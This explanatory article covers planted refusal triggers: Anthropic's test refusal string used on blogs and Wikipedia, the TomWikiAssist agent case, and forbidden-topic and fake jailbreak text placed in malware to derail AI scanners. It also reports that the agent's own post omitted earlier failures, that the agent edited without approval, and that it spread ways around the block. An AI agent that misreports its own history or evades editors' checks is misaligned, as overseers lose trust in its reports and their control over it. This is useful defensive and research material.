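# Planting refusal triggers to keep AI systems away from one's data

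## How an AI system comes to refuse a page it was asked to read

A planted refusal trigger is text or an image that someone adds to content to make an AI system reading it decline to continue. People have put such triggers on personal websites, in source code and on Wikipedia talk pages, mostly to keep AI systems from reading, summarising or reusing the content. Malware developers have also used them to keep AI scanners from examining their code. As a safety measure, companies train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A trigger provokes the same refusal in response to a page that the model would otherwise have read.

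How much protection this gives depends on what kind of software arrives at the page and what it does there.

### Where AI systems handle a page

An AI company's software can come across a page while collecting training material, answering a question, or carrying out a longer task. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs separate programs for different purposes. ClaudeBot collects pages to train future models, Claude-User requests pages because a person has asked Claude something, and Claude-SearchBot reads pages to improve search results. Many assistants answer through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents, either live or from an index built earlier, and gives them to a model to answer from.

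AI agents are models that carry out longer tasks by taking many steps, such as browsing or editing. An agent may open a web page as one of dozens, or read one code file because it has to change the next. Site owners have trouble detecting browsing agents because they use real browsers and do things that people do. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise these agents, tested seven of them against the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, and found that it detected one. A trigger inside the text appeals to site owners because it travels with the content and its author doesn't need to know who is reading.

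A refusal happens while a model is running. Either the model produces it, or another program imposes it after inspecting the model's input and output. A training crawler only downloads and stores the file, including the planted trigger. The company may later filter the collected text, and a filter might drop a page with an alarming passage, but the site owner can't count on that or observe it.

A trigger therefore can't affect a large part of AI traffic. According to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, crawling for training made up 47.6% of AI crawler requests between July and September 2026. Another 38.9% came from mixed-purpose crawlers, which may use a single fetch for training, search and live answers. Search crawling accounted for 8.3% and user-triggered fetches for 3.7%. These shares are uncertain because Cloudflare relabelled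 the series twice in three months, and its figure for search crawling in August 2026 halved from one retrieval to the next. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's own account by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, gives training a 52% share for June.

The shares also measure requests for a page rather than how often a model reads it. A search crawler can fetch a page once, and a RAG system can then give the stored copy to a model a thousand times. An agent using an ordinary browser may not be counted. The 3.7% therefore probably understates how often a running model reads a given page, though nobody has published a figure for that.

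### What can stop a running model

A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. Developers create it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples where the right reply to a harmful request is to decline. The model writes the refusal in ordinary prose, like any other answer.

A safety classifier is a separate program that monitors a model's input and output and can stop the response. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier stops a response, the developer's software receives the stop reason "refusal", with a category such as cyber and a short explanation. This counts as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic also warns that refusals will continue unless developers remove the turn that caused the first one or clear the conversation. A page with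 a planted trigger can therefore keep blocking replies to later questions until someone removes it from the conversation.

The classifier can block an answer even when the model is analysing the file correctly. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave several AI systems the same malicious file, which opened with text designed to trigger a refusal. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin a correct analysis, noting the suspicious code and even the planted text, before the safety layer replaced the answer with a refusal. Claude refused however Cohen supplied the file. Google's Gemini refused when software called it directly but read the file in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the whole file. Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether a system had a safety layer and had little to do with how capable the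 model was, and adds that they will change as companies adjust those layers.

A classifier that evaluates the entire input at once will react to a trigger at the bottom of a file as readily as to one at the top. Placement matters more for an agent that reads in order, because a trigger in the opening lines can stop it before it reads any of the real content.

Another trigger is the test refusal string, a fixed string that Anthropic documented so that developers could make Claude refuse on purpose and check their software. The September 2025 version of *Handle streaming refusals* told developers to send it as their prompt. Website owners later copied it into their pages. The string describes nothing dangerous, and the refusal doesn't depend on its meaning. This makes it more reliable than text about weapons for as long as Anthropic supports it, but it is useless against systems not built to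 recognise it.

### Page and request in one run of text

The developers who sent that string as a prompt wanted the model to refuse. When the same string appears in a web page, it interferes with what the user asked the assistant to do. This is possible because of how a model receives its input.

A scanner that checks software for malicious code might give a model an instruction from its operator, such as "you are an analyst, tell me whether this file is dangerous", and paste the file in after it. The model gets both as one run of text and, as Cohen puts it, has "no dependable way" to tell where the instructions stop and the file starts. Prompt injection is text inside content that a model mistakes for an instruction. Cohen compares it to an old weakness of databases, in which a program runs what a visitor typed into a form as if it were a command. Developers can mark where the file begins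 and ends and tell the model to treat everything in between as material to examine. That helps, but it still relies on the model to follow that instruction.

In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, mistook some search terms for commands. When users searched for "disregard", AI Overviews replied that it had disregarded the message, according to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google [Updated]* (2026). "Ignore", "stop" and "remember" had similar effects. Google acknowledged that AI Overviews were misinterpreting "some action-related queries" and promised a fix. In June, its head of search confirmed the fault with "ignore", according to MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026). These commands came from users' own queries, but if an assistant takes a command from a web page, the page's author can influence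 what the assistant does.

Someone can plant a trigger by writing an instruction, such as a request that AI systems stop reading. Forbidden-topic text, which concerns subjects that AI systems are built to avoid, needs no instruction. It only has to resemble something the system declines to handle. The difference matters for defending a system because a model that has learned to disregard commands in web pages may still refuse to process a paragraph about nerve agents. A classifier that scores the whole input can do so without determining whether the paragraph is a command.

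### Over-refusal

A model can refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. In the standard example, a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, meaning shut down a running program, and the model refuses because of the word "kill."

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, showed that a small amount of training can make a model refuse harmless requests. They fine-tuned 15 models on 2,000 examples, of which 1,800 were everyday instructions and 200 were harmful requests paired with refusals. They then tested the models on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama-2-70B, one of the larger models, complied with 64% of them. When the researchers added to each of the 200 refusals a short explanation of why the request was harmful, written by the more capable GPT-4, compliance rose to 96%. Under either training method, the model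 complied with none of the harmful requests in one test set and 1% of those in another.

Si and colleagues attribute the improvement to a weaker dependence on sensitive words. A model that has learned only to pair harmful requests with refusals relies on vocabulary, which is easy to plant. Prompting existing chat models to reason before answering also helped, though less evenly. Llama-3-8B rose from 86% to 94%, while the older Gemma-7B rose from 52% to only 68%. The experiments used short requests to open models released in 2023 and 2024, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for a current assistant reading a long page. The results still suggest a weakness in planted triggers. The more a model considers the purpose of a passage, the less likely an alarming word is to cause a refusal by itself, although a separate classifier could still intervene.

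Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about text that a system merely has to handle, in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They collected Wikipedia passages on 421 contested topics. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the passages, and they also ran them through OpenAI's moderation service, which is a classifier. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, so a planter who wants reliable refusals needs something much stronger than a neutral passage on a sensitive topic.

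The same audit found that the topics AI systems refuse change without notice. GPT-4.1 began declining far more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 started declining passages on medication abortion in early September. DeepSeek often refused subjects that are censored in China, but OpenAI's systems did not. Anyone who uses a topic as a trigger therefore depends on policies that differ between companies and may change within weeks.

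### Two precedents

People were setting off automated filters on purpose before language models came into wide use. In early 2021, police officers in Beverly Hills, California, played pop songs on their phones while members of the public filmed them. In *New Video Shows Beverly Hills Cops Playing Beatles*, VICE News described the third such recording, which involved a second officer, and inferred that the aim was to trigger Instagram's copyright filter. The filter could take the video down, and the person filming could lose their account after repeated infractions. Schneier on Security's *Deliberately Playing Copyrighted Music to Avoid Being Live-Streamed* (2021) reproduced a statement in which the police department replied that its command staff had not recommended the practice.

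Later that year, an officer in Oakland played a Taylor Swift song and told a protester, "I'm playing my music so you can't post it on YouTube." The video was still on YouTube when KQED, a public broadcaster, reported the encounter. Reason, a magazine, collected further cases under the name "copyright hacking". In one, an Illinois officer wrote in an incident report of having been advised to play music while people filmed. These cases closely resemble planted refusal triggers. The officers had no dispute over music rights, but added copyrighted music to a scene so that a filter built for record companies would suppress a recording the officers disliked.

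At the end of January 2025, Google users did something similar to their own queries, after word spread on social media that adding a swear word to a search made the AI Overview disappear. Ars Technica tried a range of adjectives in a question about turning off Google's AI results. According to Government Technology's summary of the test, every curse word removed the overview, and milder words such as "lousy" never did. Android Authority got the same effect in its own test. Google gave no reason. In *Add Fcking to Your Google Searches to Neutralize AI Summaries*, Gizmodo guessed that Google had steered its model so firmly away from profanity that the company kept it out of such searches. The extra word could also change which links came up.

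It is unclear whether it still works. The published tests date from early 2025, and Google has since changed how AI Overviews handle particular words, so the tests are weak evidence about the system as of December 2026. The method Google itself supports is a filter called Web, which users select after searching. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* offers this filter instead of an off switch, and Pixel Magazine's *Como esconder os AI Overviews do Google e recuperar a pesquisa clássica* (2026), a Portuguese guide from October, recommends it as the most direct route. In November, Tangermann (2026) complained in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* that there was still no off switch.

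### How many readings a trigger blocks

The swear-word tests measured one product on one kind of query. Someone who plants a trigger on a website usually wants to know how often it stops AI systems from taking in the page, across all systems and uses. For each system, the answer depends on four quantities.

B = Σ (s × r × d × n)

Here B is the share of AI readings of the page that the trigger blocks, and the sum runs over all the systems that read the page. For each system, s is its share of all AI readings, and r is the chance that the trigger reaches the model. The trigger may fail to reach it because many RAG systems split a page into passages and pass on only those that match the question, and because software that extracts text may discard hidden elements. The chance that the system refuses once the trigger has arrived is d, and the chance that no fallback or retry then succeeds is n.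 A fallback sends the refused request to another model that may answer it, and Anthropic now advises developers to set one up.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| System (invented) | Share of readings (s) | Trigger reaches model (r) | System refuses (d) | No fallback or retry succeeds (n) | Readings blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 50% | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| Assistant A | 10% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 4.0% |
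| Assistant B | 25% | 80% | 5% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Agent C | 15% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 0.45% |
| All systems | 100% | | | | 5.35% |

The trigger blocks about one in nineteen AI readings of the page. Leaving out training crawlers, where nothing could have refused, raises the figure only to 10.7%. A site owner who tested the page only by pasting its whole text into Assistant A might well think it safe, because Assistant A refuses every time it meets the trigger.

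Improving the trigger's performance on Assistant A could raise the blocked share of readings to 11.35% at most, because Assistant A accounts for only 10% of all readings. That maximum assumes the trigger always reaches the model and no fallback ever works. A mediocre trigger on a more popular system would raise the total further. If Assistant B refused half the time instead of one time in twenty, its refusals alone would block 9% of all readings. The blocked share could also drop suddenly, from 5.35% to 1.35%, if the maker of Assistant A stopped its system from reacting to the trigger.

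Some people who plant triggers want no AI system to get through. For them, even a high block rate is discouraging. If a trigger stopped 90% of readings and the readings were independent, the chance of it stopping ten in a row would be about 35% (0.9^10). Real readings are not independent, since a model that has refused a request will usually refuse it again, and a system that reads the page without difficulty will probably do so on every visit.

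## A Claude test string on personal websites and on Wikipedia

Anthropic's guide for developers included a test refusal string by September 2025. Bloggers publicised it in January 2026, and some people put it on their own sites to keep Claude from reading them. In March, a Wikipedia editor used it against an AI agent that was writing articles, but the string had stopped working by May.

The string let developers test how their software handled a refusal without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules, according to the security writer Nick Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. Developers needed such a test because, from the Claude 4 models onwards, a safety classifier could cut off a reply while Claude was streaming it, or sending it to their software piece by piece. In September 2025, Anthropic supplied no explanatory message with such a refusal, so the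 software had to notice that the reply had ended early and give the user a suitable message. Anthropic also charged for the text Claude had produced before the classifier intervened.

Frichette credits Austin Parker with the original research on the string's side effects. By 22 January 2026, Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, had reported that a user could apparently stop Claude by linking to Anthropic's documentation page and asking what the page was, presumably because it contained the string. Moratti expected people to hide the string in malware so that Claude couldn't analyse the malware, and to use the string to break scrapers that passed collected pages to Claude. Frichette's page links to a malware case as an example of the technique.

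Anthropic had documented another string for testing how software handles reasoning that Claude returns in concealed form. The string did not reliably have the documented effect in Frichette's limited tests across several models, so it was a poor choice of trigger.

### Aphyr's tests

The blogger Aphyr was receiving a lot of spam written by language models and added the test refusal string to every page of the blog, hoping to reduce the spam. When Aphyr then asked Claude what was on one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it.

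Aphyr hoped the string would reduce spam but did not report whether spam decreased. The tests show only that the string kept Claude from describing a page. It could only have affected spammers who had Claude read a page before writing a comment, not programs that used another company's model or posted without reading anything.

For Claude to refuse, the string also had to be inside the HTML tags that mark text as computer code. Claude ignored it in the page's header and in ordinary paragraphs. One of Aphyr's readers had added the string to some websites without those tags and commented that it hadn't seemed to work.

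Aphyr gives no reason for this. One possible cause is the software that converts web pages into Markdown, a simpler text format, before a model reads them. Underscores can mark italics in Markdown, so common converters put a backslash before each underscore in ordinary text, but not in text marked as code. Conversion would therefore alter the string, which contains underscores, if it appeared in a paragraph, and a classifier looking for an exact match would miss it. This is a guess, though it fits both reports. Whatever the cause, a site owner could see the string on the page and still have no protection.

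Caching made the string harder to test. Claude would tell the user that it was downloading a page, but it was often reading a saved copy shared among many users. Aphyr avoided this by asking for addresses that Claude had not seen before, such as test1.html and then test2.html. Aphyr expected the saved copies of the blog's existing pages to take a few days to clear. A site owner who added the string and immediately asked Claude about the page might wrongly conclude that the string did not work. Until the old copy cleared, Claude could also keep using it to answer other people's questions.

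Another reader asked whether other companies had published anything similar, and no commenter named an example. *of agents and refusals* (2026), a 13 February post on a personal site, notes that the string had recently "made the rounds" and also reports no useful equivalent for other models.

Some people wanted to protect code repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's files. Aphyr suggested putting the string in one of a repository's standard files. *of agents and refusals* recommends CLAUDE.md, a file in which programmers leave instructions for Claude, as the easiest place. Claude's coding tool loads that file when it starts work, so it would read the string before any code. But the same post notes that many programmers take a CLAUDE.md file, whatever it contains, as a sign that AI wrote the code. An author who wanted to keep AI out would therefore appear to have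 used it, and the post questions whether blocking a single company's model is worth that.

### Why one reading could stop every later reply

A page with a planted trigger keeps blocking replies because a language model has no memory of a conversation between replies. The software that runs the conversation stores the history and sends all of it, including the page, to the model again with each new message from the user.

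Suppose a user asks Claude to summarise a page that contains the string. The text of the page enters the conversation history, and the classifier stops the reply. If the user then asks how to boil an egg, the software sends the history again with the page still in it, so the classifier stops that reply too. The same happens with every later question.

Frichette calls this a "sticky" denial of service, an attack that makes a service unavailable and keeps it unavailable. It is worst in software that saves its history and reuses it the next day. Deleting the string from the original web page doesn't help then, because the software is using its own copy. Frichette treats the problem as a risk in how developers connect Claude to untrusted text, not as a flaw in Claude itself.

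The same property gave the string uses besides protecting one's writing. Frichette points out that a customer of a shared service could use it to stop an automated check on their own conduct. The string could also reveal that a service ran on Claude, which would help someone plan a more specific attack.

In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Lukasz Olejnik considers an automated reviewer. A company gives Claude a design document and asks it to decide which checks to run. If the string is in a footer or a pasted log, Claude stops before choosing any checks, so the system runs none and collects no evidence. Unless the developers planned for this, the record can look as if the review finished normally. Olejnik recommends marking such a review as incomplete and trying again by another route.

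### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a detailed chronology of the case. The account also created new articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. An AI agent built on Claude ran the account. The agent saved its own history, and its operator, Bryan Jacobs, had no alert for refusals. Jacobs was chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes financial modelling software. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) reports that he had asked the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, and stopped following its work closely after the first few.

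On 6 March, volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the agent confirmed that it was an AI when they asked. Wikipedia already barred people from using AI to write articles from scratch, and it required anyone running a bot to get approval first, which Jacobs had not done. An editor then posted the string on the account's public talk page, where editors leave messages for one another, with the comment "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch." The account went quiet, and another editor blocked it for running an unapproved bot.

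The agent's blog post *The Refusal String Attack* describes these events from the agent's side. A program on Jacobs's system ran the agent on a schedule, and each time the agent fetched its talk page as part of its work, the session ended without an error message. To Jacobs, this looked the same as a timeout or a bug. He first got a clue from a series of usage policy violations in the logs, which made it seem that the agent was doing something wrong. Jacobs therefore removed Wikipedia from the agent's list of goals, but the sessions kept failing.

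They probably kept failing because the string was already in the saved history. The agent's software supplied it at every start, even without another visit to Wikipedia. Finding the cause took twelve hours. Jacobs then changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the history that contained it.

The post compares the string to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately flag so people can check their scanners. However, people normally run the EICAR file on their own machines, whereas the string came from a stranger who wanted the agent to stop.

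Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account returned to its talk page and asked what the account was for. Wikipedia usually lets a blocked account keep writing on its own talk page. The agent answered at length a day later and named Jacobs as its operator. An editor promptly posted the string again. This time the agent kept writing and filed a complaint on the page, calling the string "targeted interference" with its participation. It also objected to the word "clanker", a term of abuse for robots, and to questions about who was running the account. An administrator then took away its access to the talk page.

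### Whether the string worked

News reports disagree about whether the killswitch worked. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* first reported the story at the end of March, and other outlets drew on it. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) states that the killswitch didn't work. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* calls it a failed attempt but says in the same sentence that it temporarily shut the agent down.

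Part of the confusion comes from the agent's own posts. *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a blog post from 12 March, reports that an editor had posted the string twice and that it "doesn't affect my responses." That was true by then, but the post omits the earlier failures, which *The Refusal String Attack* describes in detail.

The accounts are consistent when the two attempts are considered separately, because the first stopped the agent and the second did not. The Wikipedian reports that the editor the agent had accused searched the public change history of the operator's code and found that Jacobs had changed the code between the attempts. This matches the agent's description of the repair.

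The evidence has weak points. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so its posts are not a spontaneous record, and a language model can get details of its own history wrong. The Wikipedian used Claude to help analyse long talk pages. The first attempt still probably worked, because the agent's account of twelve lost hours matches the gap in activity that editors saw, and the code changed afterwards. It is harder to say how long the string alone kept the agent off Wikipedia, because the block soon prevented it from editing articles.

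A block stops an account whatever model is behind it, but only an administrator can impose one. Anyone who could edit the talk page could post the string, and it took effect as soon as the agent read the page. It also affected more than the agent's work on Wikipedia, since Jacobs's scheduled sessions kept failing after he removed the Wikipedia goal. According to ForkLog, Jacobs did not much mind the editors blocking the agent, but thought they went too far by using the string and trying to find out who he was. The editors had a reason to ask who he was, because Wikipedia holds people responsible for what their accounts do and Jacobs had not reviewed the agent's edits before they appeared.

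### Filters that remove the string

A reader of Aphyr's blog had predicted that someone would release software to remove the string from pages. On 13 March, the agent's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, submitted such a filter for NanoClaw, the open-source program on which the agent ran. clawtom (2026), in *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*, describes how it works. When the agent fetches a page or searches the web, a short piece of code checks the results for the string and replaces it with a harmless placeholder. The model then receives the rest of the text without encountering the string.

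The first version of the filter had no effect. A reviewer found that the code cleaned the text correctly but returned it under the wrong labels, so NanoClaw's underlying software ignored the cleaned copy and gave the model the original. Clawtom had written that the filter caught the string in a live attack on Wikipedia, but the submitted code could not have done so. The second attempt more likely failed because of Jacobs's separate change to the agent's main session. Clawtom corrected the labels the next day, and the filter then waited for a decision from NanoClaw's maintainers.

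The reviewer also objected that the filter looked only for an exact match, so adding a space, changing capital letters to small ones or swapping in a similar-looking character from another alphabet would get past it. Clawtom responded by making the filter ignore capitalization. The weakness is less serious here than it would be for most kinds of prompt injection, where a model can understand an instruction however it is spelled. This string had no meaning for Claude to work out, so a version altered enough to escape the filter might also have escaped Anthropic's classifier. Nobody seems to have published tests of altered versions.

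A larger gap was that the filter checked only the results of two tools, one for fetching web pages and one for searching. *The Refusal String Attack* itself lists project files on GitHub and responses from other companies' software as places where the string might appear, and an agent can reach those without using either tool. The post also recommends fetching pages in a separate process. If the string stops that process, the process that plans the agent's work can continue without having seen the string.

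Blocking a known string is easier than writing a general defence against harmful text, and one person's filter can benefit everyone who uses the same program. In Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), Bradbury reports that the agent also described how it had found the problem, and how to get around it, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A filter for a known string cannot remove forbidden-topic text, because that text can take any wording.

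### Wikipedia's rule on AI text

On 20 March 2026, two weeks after editors identified TomWikiAssist, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to generate or rewrite article content. It did so because, according to the text quoted by Gizmodo, AI-generated writing often violates the encyclopedia's core content policies. Editors may still use a model to suggest copyedits to their own writing and to help translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages.

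*AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) traces the proposal to Chaotic Enby, the editor who had blocked TomWikiAssist. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that looks for and removes AI-written text, helped draft it. Editors had previously been too divided to agree on a strict rule, but Chaotic Enby told 404 Media that cautious optimism among the holdouts was turning to "genuine worry." Gadget Review reports that the vote was 40 to 2.

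TomWikiAssist may have added to that worry, but it did not start the debate. According to The Wikipedian, editors had been discussing how to protect the site from AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that grew to more than 140 comments. Some thought the existing rule against bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that an agent could work at a human pace and would not stand out the way older bots did.

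The new guideline applies whichever company's model wrote the text, which matters because the agents that followed were not necessarily built on Claude. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-generated edits through residential proxies, services that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. It ignored warnings, then stopped editing, and editors blocked it. In October, Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that an investigation by the foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, had found that agents operated by OpenAI had attempted unauthorised edits. The string would have had no effect on those agents. Some of the attempted edits were apparently designed to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites.

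The guideline is also limited, because editors have to notice AI text before they can enforce it. TomWikiAssist admitted that it was an AI agent as soon as editors asked. According to ForkLog, Chaotic Enby considered this lucky, because other agents' operators have a reason to hide what they are doing. Editors also had to suspect an agent before they could use the string. The editor who posted it already knew that the account ran on Claude and that the agent was likely to read its talk page.

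### How many sites carried it

Nobody appears to have counted the websites or repositories that carried the string, so its spread is known only from anecdotes. Aphyr put it on a whole blog, and at least one reader had already tried it elsewhere. *of agents and refusals* reproduces both of Anthropic's strings and adds a spoof third that alludes to an old legal fight over a leaked encryption key for film discs. These cases show that the idea spread among people who write about software, but they can't be used to estimate how many sites used the string or how often it blocked an AI system from reading one.

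Searching the web for the string would not settle the question either, because the results would include Anthropic's documentation, security articles and the code of filters like the one for NanoClaw, none of which is an attempt to keep Claude away. They would also include pages with the string in an ordinary paragraph, where, judging by Aphyr's tests, it never worked.

### Removal in 2026

Another of Aphyr's readers predicted that Anthropic would notice what people were doing and remove the string from its documentation in about two days, but the removal took several months. By 13 May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* no longer offered a test string, though its other advice on handling refusals was much the same. Anthropic gave no reason there and does not seem to have announced the change elsewhere.

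Removing the string from the documentation would not by itself have stopped it working, since anyone could copy it from a blog. The evidence that Claude's behaviour changed is a notice on Frichette's page. According to the notice, Anthropic had patched the string as of May 2026, and it no longer triggered a refusal through the developer interface. Frichette does not list the models tested or mention Claude's own chat application, where Aphyr had seen the string work. The developer interface and the chat application may have changed at different times.

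If the patch came in May, the string was useful as a planted trigger for about four months after it became widely known. Developers also lost their documented way to cause a refusal on demand. As of November, Anthropic had not put a test string back in the guide.

People who had put the string on their sites saw no change, and they would have to ask Claude about a page to find out that the string no longer does anything.

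## Weapons and censored topics planted in code

Anthropic's test string didn't work on other companies' models, so people who wanted to stop those models turned to text about forbidden topics, such as weapons or politically censored events. Programmers were sharing ideas for such text in February 2026. By June it had appeared in malware, and security researchers were testing how AI systems reacted to it.

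### Suggestions on a programming forum

On 23 February 2026, a programmer asked an online forum for short phrases that would make any AI agent refuse to process a personal project. The programmer already knew about Anthropic's string and wanted something similar for the other models.

One person suggested questions about Chinese politics, which they said stopped most models made in China, though they conceded that those models accounted for little traffic. Others suggested requests for help with killing someone or building a bomb, along with slurs, piracy and mocking pictures of famous people. Someone linked to a public collection of harmful requests that models tend to refuse. Another suggestion in the same thread was to use the test phrases from a project that removes the safeguards from models people run on their own computers, on the theory that those phrases would also work on larger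 models. The project is also a problem for anyone planting triggers, because a model altered in this way will refuse very little.

Several people misunderstood the question and listed the stock phrases and punctuation that make readers suspect a text is AI-generated. A sceptic replied that only a company's engineers could supply a phrase like Anthropic's, and that guessing one was almost impossible. Someone else answered that plenty of ordinary harmful requests would work just as well.

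The sceptic was right about reserved strings, which are too long and random to guess. Harmful requests are easy to guess, but most of the suggestions were things a user might ask a chatbot directly. The programmer needed text that would stop a model from working on a file even when the user's request was harmless. A couple of people said from experience that their suggestions worked, but nobody described trying one inside a file or a web page. Models can treat a direct request very differently from text they are given to process, since those in the audit by Dai and colleagues rarely refused to repeat passages on contested topics.

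Malware authors don't have to worry about offending readers, but one reply also warned that the worst slurs would be unsuitable in any part of the project that people read.

### The Hades malware

Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that spreads through packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries. It steals passwords and access keys from programmers' computers. If the stolen keys allow it to publish packages, it publishes infected versions of them. JFrog (2026), a software security company, described a wave that had hijacked 96 package versions belonging to Red Hat's cloud services. On 6 June, JFrog began finding a new variant in Python packages. According to SC Media, the variant is called Hades because of the Greek mythology markers in the online repositories where it puts stolen data.

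Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counted 471 affected package versions in the wider campaign, 411 for JavaScript and 60 for Python. Planted text appeared in only part of the campaign, and JFrog named four Python packages that contained it.

In the files Socket examined, the malicious code came after a long comment containing fake system instructions and text on prohibited subjects. A comment is a note for programmers that the computer skips when running the program, so the planted text had no effect on the malware. A language model reading the file would receive the comment with the rest of the code. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes a comment that first tells the model it has no safety rules and then asks it for biological and nuclear weapons.

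Researchers interpreted this text differently. In its update of 7 June, JFrog treated it as a jailbreak, an attempt to talk AI coding assistants out of their safety rules when a programmer opened an infected project. Socket thought it was meant to disrupt scanners, and that a refusal was one possible result. A week later, Cohen, also at JFrog, examined a Shai-Hulud sample that opened with text made to look like classified weapons documents, and concluded that its author wanted the model to stop reading. The attacker could benefit whether the model wrote about weapons as requested or refused, because in both cases it would not be examining the file.

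Other malware authors have tried to get AI systems to judge their code harmless. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text addressed to AI systems. The earliest family opens with a two-line comment meant to assure any AI that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman and colleagues at Cisco's Talos research group found the same comment, word for word, in nine more scripts from at least four actors. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its reuse is weak evidence that it works.

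ESET, a security company, reports in *GuardBreaker* that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 put a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads further malware. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. *GuardBreaker* also describes a package that repeated one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would hit its input limit before reaching the malicious part.

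### One malicious file, several AI systems

Cohen gave several AI systems the malicious Shai-Hulud sample with the weapons text. Cohen did this through the usual ways of using such systems, including chatbots, developer APIs, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and a model running on a local computer. Claude refused however Cohen supplied the file, while the systems that read to the end pointed out both the planted text and the disguised code.

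Gemini is the best evidence for Cohen's view that the safety classifier around the model mattered more than the model's skill. The same model identified the malware in its chatbot but refused when used through its developer interface. A small model running on someone's own computer could therefore be more useful for this job than a much more capable one behind a classifier.

Cohen tested one file and does not report trying it with the weapons text removed. The malware itself could therefore have contributed to some of the refusals, since safety classifiers also check for malicious code. Testing one file also can't establish how often the method works on other files, or which part of the planted text mattered. The results for ChatGPT and DeepSeek may not hold for planted text on other subjects. DeepSeek, for example, often refused censored Chinese topics in the audit by Dai and colleagues.

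In an informal test reported by Tom's Hardware, a user of the social network X asked Claude Fable to scan a Hades file and got the message "Chat paused". The article calls the test unscientific and says that people don't expect the trick to be widely effective. It also warns that a programmer who casually asks a chatbot about a package could be told that it is safe. The X user's result doesn't support that concern, because a paused chat makes it obvious that the check didn't finish. The danger is greater in automated systems, where nobody may see the message.

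Socket's AI scanner caught one of the malicious packages, which led a commenter on Schneier (2026), *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, to ask whether the scanner had worked despite the planted text. The scanner probably never processed that text, because the package contained only a loader, a small program that looks for the main malicious file elsewhere on the computer. The planted comment was in the main file.

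### The Servicepipe script

In October 2026, the researcher veritas found text about forbidden topics in a script that ordinary websites were using. For *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (2026), veritas had crawled 10,000 websites to collect fingerprinting scripts, which websites use to recognise visitors and detect bots. These scripts tell browsers apart by small differences, such as how each one draws the same shapes and text.

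One of the scripts came from a domain linked to Servicepipe, a Russian company. The script was obfuscated, or deliberately made hard to read. Obfuscation usually replaces the names in a program with gibberish, but some functions in this script had names suggesting they calculated lethal doses of poisons and medicines. Veritas suspected the names were there to stop AI systems from helping people understand the code.

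Clive Robinson had anticipated this four months earlier in a comment on Schneier's post. He pointed out that a planter could use the names in a program instead of comments, because a model reads names too, while the computer treats them only as labels. Names are a little harder to remove than comments, because a scanner can delete every comment without affecting the program but has to replace a name everywhere it is used. Ordinary programming tools can do that automatically, without AI.

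Veritas asked GPT-6 Astra to untangle the script and explained that the script's names seemed intended to mislead AI systems. Astra refused, citing safety risks around biological research, and still refused with a setting called Daybreak Blue switched on. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, complied with the same prompt.

Astra's explanation makes it likely that the planted text caused the refusal, because recognising browsers has nothing to do with biology. The cause is less clear in Cohen's test, where the malware itself could also have triggered the refusal. The result also shows that a system may still refuse after being told about the trick. This might happen because a classifier reacts to dangerous words wherever they appear, but a refusal learned in training could look the same to a user.

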